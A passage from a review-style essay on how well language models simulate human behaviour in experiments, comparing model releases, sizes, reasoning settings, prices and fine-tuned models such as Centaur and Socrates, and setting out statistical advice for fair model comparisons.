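| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 93% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.70 | 93% | 0.32 |
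| Llama 3.3 | 0.65 | 71% | 0.40 |

The paper's summary describes the newest release as the worst on two of the three measures, but by these figures it was the worst on all three. The differences are small. The drop from 93% to 71% means Llama 3.3 got the direction wrong for three more combinations than the older releases. With only 14 combinations, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result is a reason to check each release, but it doesn't prove that Llama got worse.

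*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) found larger changes between releases in proprietary models. The study used a phonemic fluency task, in which people have one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they can. The 106 human participants averaged about 17 correct words each and produced 476 different words in total. Qiu and colleagues tested 34 models in 45 configurations, telling each model a participant's age, education and number of correct words and asking it to produce that person's list of words.

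No model came close to the human variety. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 74, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 110. OpenAI's models went the other way, from 73 for GPT-4.1 to 130 for GPT-5 and up to 158 for GPT-5.2. The open-weight Kimi K2 and Qwen3 produced 96 and 93, more than some proprietary models and fewer than others. (These figures cover only the 21 configurations that kept closely to the requested number of words. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that didn't.)

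### Small open-weight models in strategic games

Two open-weight models of the same size can behave very differently. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played simple games in pairs. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the cooperator gets S. Varying T from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10 gives 121 games.

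Game theory's standard prediction is that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only their own strategy. When S is above 5 and T is below 10, for example, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so both players should always cooperate. But people cooperated at distinctly high rates only in games where S was at least as large as T. A cooperator can't score lower than the other player in those games, which many people seem to have cared about.

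The researchers compared the cooperation rates of three open-weight models with those of people and with the equilibrium:

| | Parameters (billions) | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.78 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 72% |

Llama's play matched people's more closely than the equilibrium prediction did, while Qwen played almost as game theory prescribes. Neither size nor ownership can explain this difference. The study suggests that Qwen may have been trained on more game theory or may reason better about strategy, and in either case the more rational model would reproduce human behaviour less well.

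Llama matched people only approximately. The mean squared difference was 0.031, a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game (√0.031), compared with 31 points for the equilibrium. The researchers gave the models shorter, clearer instructions than the festival visitors had received, and rewrote them repeatedly until the models' answers seemed plausible. A second model then removed answers that contained logical errors, but nobody filtered the visitors' answers this way. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have preregistered predictions for games that people haven't yet played, which will be a fairer test.

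The match doesn't seem to extend to other versions of such games. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open-weight models, including the same Llama and Qwen models, in games with several rounds. All five behaved differently from people. When opponents were shuffled, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

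Proprietary models have similar problems. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies of strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. The review describes all fifteen studies as direct comparisons with people, but lists at least two as having no human participants. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers only commercial models and finds that cooperation differs across providers and model generations.

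### Does longer reasoning help?

Providers charge for the text a reasoning model writes before answering, so longer reasoning makes each simulated answer more expensive. To test whether longer reasoning improves forecasts, Hu and colleagues changed the reasoning setting of two models and told two others to think step by step. Li and colleagues changed the reasoning setting of GPT-5 when it role-played a participant.

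| Model | Benchmark | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimBench | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SimBench | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimBench | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SimBench | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| GPT-5 | SP-ABCBench | 60.02 | 59.07 |

Two scores rose and three fell, none by more than 1.5 points. The four changes on SimBench average −0.3 points, while doubling the size of a Llama assistant added about five points on the same benchmark.

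Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational for questions that people answer by rule of thumb. This would make sense if the assistants in SimBench were role-playing participants, but they were estimating percentages, and thinking carefully about other people's rules of thumb shouldn't make a forecast worse. A simpler explanation is that the forecasts were limited by the models' knowledge of people, which more reasoning can't increase.

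*OmniSimulator* (2026) adds newer evidence for the same conclusion. It tested how well Qwen3 models of several sizes predict a user's decisions from a long record of earlier behaviour, with and without their built-in thinking mode. Thinking brought little or no consistent gain at any size and sometimes lowered the score, even though the task seems well suited to reasoning. The paper attributes this to the structure of the reasoning rather than its length, and proposes a method that guides the model through set steps.

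The effect of reasoning on variety depends on the developer. In the fluency task, turning on thinking cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output from 226 different words to 137 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 110 to 77, but hardly changed Claude 4 Sonnet's (74 and 73). In GPT-5.2, more reasoning increased variety, from 139 words at the low setting to 149 at medium and 158 at high, but the 19 extra words closed only about 6% of the gap between the low setting and people.

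Reasoning can still help a model that otherwise wouldn't follow the task. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word choice, it cooperated almost at random. It showed the humanlike pattern only after they had it work through the payoffs in writing. An 8-billion-parameter model probably can't compare four payoffs in one step, whereas a large model answering a survey question doesn't have that difficulty.

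Reasoning models also resemble people in which problems take more effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found that, when the task was to find the best explanation for something, the length of a model's written reasoning was related to the time people took. Models and people also tended to make similar errors. The length of a model's reasoning might therefore help predict which questions people will find difficult. Paying for longer reasoning may not improve the prediction, though, because *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget has only modest effects on how well the model's effort tracks people's.

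### What a higher price buys

Price depends heavily on when a model came out. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. An older model can therefore cost hundreds of times as much as a newer one that scores the same.

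The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 66% per quarter. At that rate, the same score costs 88% less after six months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition lowers the price. So part of a flagship model's price is for having that performance early, which is worth little to a researcher who can wait to run a survey.

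These estimates concern general ability rather than fidelity to people, because the five benchmarks in the full analysis in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Price is an imperfect measure of ability, which is an imperfect measure of fidelity. For Canadians' survey answers, the results of Ziems and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.77 between ability and fidelity. If price had a correlation of 0.7 with ability and no other connection with fidelity, price and fidelity would correlate at about 0.54 (0.7 × 0.77). For Pakistan, where the correlation between ability and fidelity is much weaker, the figure would be about 0.17.

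Cheaper models also did better in two direct comparisons. GPT-4.1 came last on SP-ABCBench, although its list price per token was about 20 times that of the top model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the fluency task, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 149 different words and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro only 83. But GPT-5 produced more than GPT-5 Mini (130 against 95), so choosing the cheapest model isn't reliable either.

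### Why more answers don't correct a poor model

A researcher who picks a cheap model might spend the savings on more simulated participants. Whether this helps depends on why the model's answers differ from people's.

Let θ be the true human value, such as the share of people who support a policy, and let μ be the share that the model would report if it answered an unlimited number of times. The average of N answers misses the human value by

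(average − θ) = (average − μ) + (μ − θ)

The first part is chance, and the second is the model's bias. Chance errors are as likely to be positive as negative and average out to zero, so when both sides are squared and averaged over many possible samples, the product of the two parts disappears. For independent answers, this leaves

expected squared error = bias² + variance/N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Suppose 60% of people support the policy, but a cheap model settles at 50% and an expensive one at 56%:

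| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance/N | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 11.2 |
| Cheap | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000025 | 10.0 |
| Expensive | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 6.4 |

Collecting 100 times as many answers from the cheap model improves its estimate by about one percentage point, but the estimate is still worse than the expensive model's with 100 answers. After 25 answers (0.25/0.01), bias contributes as much error as chance. The extra answers can also be misleading, because with 10,000 of them the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 51%, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

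The expensive model does better in this calculation only because its assumed bias is smaller. If the cheap model had settled at 56% and the expensive one at 50%, the cheap one would have been better at any budget. More answers also help to measure a difference between two conditions if the model is wrong by the same amount in both, because the biases cancel.

Mixing several models reduces bias only if they are wrong in different directions. Qiu and colleagues drew each simulated participant's list from a randomly chosen model. Across 1,000 such mixtures, they found an average of 179 different words, and even the most varied mixture (214) had fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. For any two models, about three-quarters of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, so the models mostly left out the same unusual words.

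Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also found that neither bigger models nor more data improved their simulated survey respondents. Their system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the report through Verasight, a polling firm that surveys real people and so has an interest in this result.

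### What open weights allow

However well an open-weight assistant scores, its developer often releases the base model too, which may be better than the assistant at predicting the choices people make in a series.

Researchers can also read off the probability of every answer. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7, they know that 70% of its answers would be "accept" over unlimited runs of that prompt, without running it thousands of times. This removes the variance term from the formula above with a single run, but the bias remains.

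Keeping a downloaded copy also protects a study from changes between releases like those seen in Llama and Claude. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose open models partly for this reason, since most earlier work on games had relied on commercial models that others couldn't inspect. But Lee and Wang, who identified their models by public release labels, acknowledge that exact reproduction would require checksums, short codes that confirm two files are identical. The hardware also costs money, and the main Llama simulation of 441 games, including the new ones, took nearly 19 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

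Retraining an open-weight model on human answers can also reduce the bias, which collecting more answers from the original model will not do.

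## Can a small model trained on human data match a large one?

A small model trained on human choices can match a much larger one at predicting the choices of new participants in experiments from its training data. Larger models from the same family still do better on unfamiliar experiments.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. To fine-tune a model on human choices, researchers write out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The model predicts each choice from the text before it, and training adjusts the parameters to make the person's choice more probable. Researchers compute the loss only on the choices, so the model isn't trained to write instructions.

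Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter is a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. If W is one of them, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 8 contains only about 131,000 (2 × 8 × 8,192). A higher rank lets training make more complicated changes.

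### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this method to make Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The rank-8 adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one data-centre graphics processor.

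A tenth of the participants in each experiment were kept for testing. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task with two slot machines, it scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. It tried uncertain options about as often as people did, which many language models fail to do.

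Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments outside Centaur's training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar learning task with magic carpets, and the NLL fell from 0.63 for Llama to 0.51 for Centaur. Another added a third slot machine (0.62 to 0.42), and the last used logic questions based on a law school admission test (1.92 to 1.65). Centaur predicted people well on six other types of experiment, while smaller models did so less consistently. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* later confirmed that Centaur does better on new tasks, by an average of d = 0.28.

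### Size matters little in familiar experiments

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tests whether Centaur needed 70 billion parameters by training fourteen base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. The main comparisons use eight Qwen3 and Llama models, because some of the others can't read the longest transcripts in full.

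On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, fine-tuning lowered the NLL of these eight models by 0.188 on average. The NLL of the fine-tuned Qwen with 14 billion parameters was only 0.019 lower than that of the fine-tuned Qwen with 0.6 billion. Fine-tuning therefore made people's choices about 21% more probable under the model, while the larger size made them about 2% more probable. Small models gained the most from fine-tuning because large ones had already predicted people better before it.

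A higher adapter rank can make up for a smaller model. With a rank-4 adapter, a model needed 8 billion parameters to match Centaur. It needed 3 billion at rank 8, 1.7 billion at rank 16, and 0.6 billion from rank 32 upwards. A model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters can therefore match it on familiar experiments.

The match is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Centaur was trained only at rank 8 and might also improve with larger adapters. When Gobet reran Centaur, it also scored somewhat worse than its developers had reported, probably because of software differences. The rerun averaged 0.524 over 38 tasks, compared with about 0.510 for the published scores on the same tasks. (These averages count every task equally, while the 0.44 above counts every choice equally.) The smallest Qwen reached 0.513 at rank 64, so it would narrowly miss the published score.

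Adding more participants to the training data brought diminishing gains. With each doubling of the data, from a sixteenth of Psych-101 to all of it, the 14-billion-parameter model's gains were 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The models seem to be approaching a limit, which could be the randomness in people's choices or something that this kind of training can't learn. Such a limit may also explain why performance on some tasks didn't change with model size when Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models on Psych-101.

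### Size matters more in unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet then tested the same models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data. The gap between the best and worst of the eight main models grew from 0.028 to 0.244. The table shows the NLL of the smallest and largest model in each family, before and after fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
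|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the large models' advantage in familiar experiments but little of it in unfamiliar ones. It still helped every model in the unfamiliar ones, by 0.08 to 0.12, but model size mattered at least as much there. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat an untuned Qwen3-14B on familiar experiments, but only the fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters beat it on unfamiliar ones.

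So a larger model mainly offers better transfer to new tasks, and how much better depends on how new the task is. Two of the unfamiliar experiments involved learning which options pay best, as many in Psych-101 do, and on these the 14-billion-parameter Qwen beat the smallest one by only 0.01 and 0.02. The difference was 0.41 in a game about working out which object a speaker means, and 0.48 in another language task. A small model may therefore be good enough for a new variation on a well-studied task, but not for a different kind of task.

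Size is also a less reliable guide across model families. Centaur averaged 0.82 on the unfamiliar experiments, slightly worse than the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen, a newer model with a fifth of Centaur's parameters. The gap comes from a single experiment in which people estimated their chance of getting a shock. Without that experiment, the two models tie at 0.64.

Oh and Gobet suspect that adding more kinds of experiment to the training data would help more than adding participants. They didn't test this, because even their smallest training set included all 160 experiments.

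Centaur also seems to have trouble with unfamiliar wording. Schröder and colleagues included it in their test with reworded moral scenarios and found that its answers, too, differed notably from people's. They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect such models to generalise to new tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the gains on unfamiliar experiments. But those gains are averages, so a researcher can't tell from them whether the model will fail on a particular new experiment.

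### Do these models ignore the task?

Good predictions might come from a shortcut. Someone who has pressed the left button ten times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without information about what the buttons do. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when given little more than a person's earlier choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that removing the instructions reduced its accuracy only slightly. Each pair tested the model on four experiments.

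If the objection is right, a small model could match Centaur simply because both have learned to continue a sequence of button presses. Oh and Gobet tested this on 27 experiments by removing information in steps. They first removed the instructions. Next they replaced the instructions with a list of the available responses and masked the content, so that "get 85 points" became "get some points". Finally they removed everything except that list and the person's earlier choices.

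They measured how much of the model's predictive information survived each step:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − original NLL)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the NLL of random guessing. R is 1 if the model's NLL does not rise and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.69, so a model whose NLL rises from 0.30 to 0.50 has an R of about 0.5.

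| What the model saw | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Content masked | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Masking the content caused by far the largest loss. The paper's abstract gives it as 75.7% of the learned information, but that figure is masking's share of the total fall in R, the paper's measure, from 1.00 to −0.26. Masking lowered R from 0.84 to below zero, a loss of about 96% of the original information.

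This is good evidence that the models use what participants saw and were told. But a few very bad results pull down the average, so the models may still use shortcuts on particular tasks. Given only the earlier choices, they still did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments. Judging by its published scores, Centaur kept more than half of its information in about a third of them. It kept about 83% in the Columbia card task, where people keep turning over cards until they stop or hit a loss.

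The test may also exaggerate how much the models depend on the content. Their training data included no masked transcripts, so they may have treated "some points" as a real outcome. In two experiments, they did better when the trials were removed than when the content was masked. In two others, they did better with masked content than with the full content and no instructions. Training a new model on only the earlier choices would give a fairer estimate of how well those choices predict behaviour. The test also leaves out most memory tasks, because masking the words people had to remember makes the task impossible.

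A second check tested whether the order of earlier trials affects the fine-tuned models' predictions only when it should. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each set of three was unrelated to the last. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the predictions. In another, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in that experiment. Both results are as they should be, but two experiments are too few to show that this holds generally.

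### Survey experiments

Psych-101 consists mostly of laboratory tasks in which people make many choices in a row. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of survey experiments, SocSci210, for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. It has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 studies. In each example, the model is given a person's demographic details, the material they read and a question, and learns to predict their answer.

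The researchers created the Socrates models by fine-tuning two assistants, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, on 170 of the studies, then tested them on the other 40. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Individual accuracy measures how close each prediction was to the person's real answer, so a near miss gets partial credit.

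| Model | Distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning before answering | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 70.3% |
| Socrates-Llama-8B | 0.153 | 69.1% |
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |

Socrates-Qwen-14B's distance was 26% lower than the original Qwen's and 13% lower than GPT-4o's. (The conference abstract by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36% and 15%, which don't match this table.) Its lead over GPT-4o shrank to 6% when GPT-4o was given five answers from the most similar training question. Having the original Qwen reason before answering produced much of the same improvement without training.

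Individual accuracy fell, as it usually does when a model reproduces the spread of answers. Training Qwen instead to prefer a person's real answer to one from somebody with different demographics raised its accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181. Researchers therefore have to decide before training whether to predict individuals or whole groups.

The two Socrates models performed almost equally well on unseen studies, although the original Llama had been clearly worse than the original Qwen. This seems to differ from the result on Psych-201, where size still mattered after fine-tuning. But the unseen surveys resembled the training surveys in format and population, so they were probably easier to generalise to than a new kind of laboratory task. Comparing only two models from different families also gives little evidence about the effect of size.

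Training on part of a study helped far more. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on some of a study's experimental conditions, its distance on the others fell from 0.219 to 0.077, and to 0.063 when the training examples included written explanations. Predicting a new question in a study the model had trained on was harder, and the lowest distance was 0.114. A researcher who has already tested several messages on people could therefore use a small model to screen further messages with the same outcome question.

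Kolluri and colleagues estimated the best possible distance on unseen studies by resampling the human answers and measuring how far each new sample was from the original. They got 0.125, which would mean that Socrates is already close to the limit. That figure looks too high, because SocSci210 has nearly 500 responses on average per combination of material and question, and resampling that many should give a distance below 0.02. Unless most of the groups they scored were very small, there is much more room for improvement than their estimate implies.

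The only proprietary model in the comparison is GPT-4o, from 2024. But Ye and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, Chiron, had smaller errors in effect size than GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so training on human data can still give a smaller model an advantage over recent flagships.

The type of human data also matters. When Oh and Gobet tested the Socrates models on Psych-101, Socrates-Qwen-14B had an average NLL of 8.65, while an untuned Qwen3-14B had 0.87. An NLL of 8.65 means giving people's actual choices a probability of about 0.02%, far worse than guessing. The score is probably this bad because Socrates was trained to produce answers in a survey format, more than because it lost the ability to predict how people behave. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a model trained on survey answers will work in a laboratory task without further training.

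## How should a fair comparison of models be run?

A fair comparison changes one property of a model at a time, tests every model under the same conditions, and covers enough studies to detect a difference large enough to matter. Existing comparisons meet only some of these requirements. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of ten models and four specifications, but on only twelve studies. Ziems and colleagues isolated the effect of training compute only in small base models.

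### Change one thing at a time

The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models that share an architecture, training text and post-training. Models in the same family can still differ in these respects. Oh and Gobet used two families, SmolLM and OLMo, in which the larger model was also newer and had a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Half of the Psych-101 transcripts are longer than about 4,200 tokens. The newer models lost 2.5% of the trials because transcripts didn't fit, while the older SmolLM models lost 25% and the older OLMo model 40%. A larger model in these families might therefore predict people better only because it had more of their history. Cutting every transcript to fit the shortest context window removes that advantage.

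To isolate post-training, researchers can compare each assistant with its own base model, stored at the same numerical precision.

A comparison can't isolate price or openness in this way, because publishing a model's parameters or charging more for it doesn't change its answers. Any difference must come from something else, such as size, age or training. It is more useful to find out which model reproduces human behaviour most faithfully for a given budget on a given date. This requires comparing a developer's cheap models with its flagship models from the same generation, and the best proprietary models with the best open-weight models available at the same time.

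### Don't reward a lucky prompt

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a well-known test by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in which a model fills in one missing survey answer from a respondent's other answers. The score is the correlation between the associations in the human data and those in the simulated data. The original study got 0.72 with GPT-3. Cummins tried 66 setups, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt format and the background information. The score ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 setups that produced enough usable answers.

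The best setup in that test used GPT-3.5 Turbo with full background information and a high temperature. A setup with the same model, temperature and level of detail ranked in the bottom third at reproducing the correlation between two psychological scales. Cummins found no general advantage for newer models, but tested only the small versions of GPT-5.

Because of results like these, researchers should test every model with every specification. But reporting only each model's best score will overstate how good the models are. Suppose a model is equally good with every prompt, and its measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of four prompts will score about 0.03 too high on average, and the best of twenty about 0.056 too high. Trying twenty prompts on a favourite model and one on its rival can therefore produce a gap of more than 0.05 between two equally good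 models.

Each model's specification should be chosen on one set of studies and scored on another. Holding back some participants from the same study isn't enough. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) illustrates this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. If people give away $6 to $9 out of $20, a prompt telling the model to offer a random amount in that range will match any subset of them, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide.

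Manning and Horton chose their prompts using a few published games, then tested them against the choices of 4,500 people in 1,500 new games, drawn at random from a set of 883,320. GPT-4o assigned about 1.5 times as much probability to people's actual choices with these prompts as without them. The study compared prompts rather than models, but the same design could be used to compare models of different sizes.

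The studies used to choose a setup also need enough human data. When Cummins split 85 people in half, the setup that came within 0.003 of the first half's correlation missed the second half's by 0.381. In the survey test, with 500 people, the chosen setup's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

### Settle the answer format and settings in advance

An assistant may do best when it states percentages, and a base model when researchers read its token probabilities. Researchers should test each model in the form that suits it, but they should also report results in a form that all models can use, such as one sampled answer per simulated participant, so that base models and assistants can be compared on equal terms.

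In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect that as models undergo more post-training, asking them to predict people's behaviour as an expert would will work better compared with asking them to play those people. They recommend keeping both methods and tracking the difference between them.

Temperature also needs a fixed value, because it can change a ranking even though Liu and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect. When Gemma 4 26B played participants with life stories, its PAS ranged from 0.426 to 0.506 over five temperatures. That range is more than three times the gap the researchers found between proprietary and open-weight models.

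Refusals can also distort a comparison. In Cummins's survey test, some models refused to guess a respondent's age, gender or race, and the number of respondents with complete simulated answers ranged from none to all 500, depending on the setup. If researchers drop the incomplete cases, a model can score higher by refusing the difficult ones. Researchers could prevent this by scoring each missing answer as an even split between the options and reporting how many were missing.

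### Include null effects and demanding baselines

A comparison should report the direction and size of effects, the distribution of answers and the accuracy for individuals, each next to its noise ceiling. One measure is not enough because, across the 252 setups in Cummins's test with the two scales, performance on one measure was usually a poor guide to performance on another.

The ceiling matters most when the human sample is small. Between two random halves of Cummins's 85 participants, the correlations between the scales typically differed by 0.24. The typical error of the simulations, 0.26, was hardly larger, so these data can't show which setup is best. In 99.7% of the random splits, at least one setup came closer to one half of the participants than the other half did, but with so many setups, some were bound to do so by luck.

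The studies should include some in which large human samples showed practically no effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ziyan Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. A model with both rates would be right about 81% of the real effects and 17% of the null ones, an average of 49%, no better than chance.

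A uniform guess is the easiest baseline to beat. Human forecasters are harder to beat, as is a simple statistical model, such as one that predicts the average effect from similar earlier studies or a person's answer from age and education. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared models with people at predicting new results. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople, 0.82 for GPT-3.5, and 0.25 and −0.09 for two versions of GPT-3. (Anthis and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of variation predicted, but one is negative, so they must be correlations.) A comparison of only the three older models would have shown a large improvement between generations, but not that all three did worse than laypeople.

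### Use studies the models can't have seen

Hullman and colleagues point out that developers of the largest proprietary models usually disclose only the cutoff date of their training data, so outsiders can't check which studies a model has seen. The safest studies to test on are therefore unpublished ones, or ones that appeared after the latest cutoff date of the models being compared.

Another solution is to sample studies at random from a defined set, as in Manning and Horton's games. If a model has memorised some of the set, the sample will contain about the same share of memorised studies, so the score is still right for the set as a whole. It may not be right for studies outside the set.

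Researchers can also check whether a model recognises an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of guidelines for simulating groups, counts a model as aware if it can name the phenomenon under study and explain how it works. The result is worth recording, but the check can't replace new studies, because models in HumanStudy-Bench recognised experiments they failed to reproduce.

The choice of topics also limits how far the results generalise. In the replication by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

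### Count studies, not simulated people

The studies in a benchmark are a sample of those it could have included, so the uncertainty about how a model will do in a new study depends mainly on how many studies the benchmark contains. Hullman and colleagues trace this argument to the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who made it in 1973 about the words and sentences used in experiments.

To compare two models, researchers can take the difference between their scores in each study and average these differences. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the average by

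t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of studies, and t is a multiplier that is 2.2 for 12 studies and close to 2 for 60 or more. If s is 0.2, twelve studies give 2.2 × 0.2/√12, or about ±0.13. A gap of 0.05 would be invisible.

| Studies | 95% interval | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±0.13 | 12% |
| 62 | ±0.05 | 49% |
| 128 | ±0.035 | 80% |

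An interval of ±0.05 requires about 62 studies, but with that many, a true gap of 0.05 has about a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. Raising that to 80% requires about twice as many studies.

The assumed value of 0.2 may be too low for scores as polarised as those in HumanStudy-Bench. Suppose two models score the same in ten of twelve studies, and each perfectly reproduces one of the remaining two studies while the other model fails completely. The standard deviation is then 0.43, and the interval is ±0.27. A small pilot would give a better estimate of s for deciding how many studies to run.

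Simulating more participants won't solve this problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between studies. If the standard deviation between studies is 0.2, using twelve studies gives a standard error of 0.058. In HumanStudy-Bench, noise within the studies contributes a standard error of only 0.014 or less to a model's score.

### What published guidance adds

Much of the published guidance addresses whether to trust one simulation rather than how to rank several models. Hullman and colleagues contrast two strategies. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers for the study at hand and use them to correct the simulation. Hullman and colleagues consider heuristic validation good enough for exploring ideas, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

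A model can be accurate overall and still give the wrong answer to the research question. If it slightly overestimates donations by supporters of one party and slightly underestimates those by supporters of the other, the errors may cancel out in the average but distort the difference between the parties. In a demonstration by Naoki Egami and colleagues, a model predicted 90% of the human labels correctly, yet using its predictions in a regression biased the result by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The model that does best in a fair comparison may therefore still need calibration.

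One form of calibration, called prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

Ȳ − λ(F_same − F_new)

Ȳ is the average human answer, F_same is the model's average prediction for those same people, and F_new is its average prediction for a much larger simulated sample of the same population. If the human sample contains too many supporters of a policy, a good model's predictions for that sample will also be too high, and the difference between the two F terms corrects for the imbalance. The weight λ depends on how informative the model's predictions are, and is close to zero if they are uninformative. The method therefore doesn't require an unbiased model.

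This suggests a way to judge whether a more expensive model is worth its price. With plenty of simulated answers, n human answers become worth about

n/(1 − r²)

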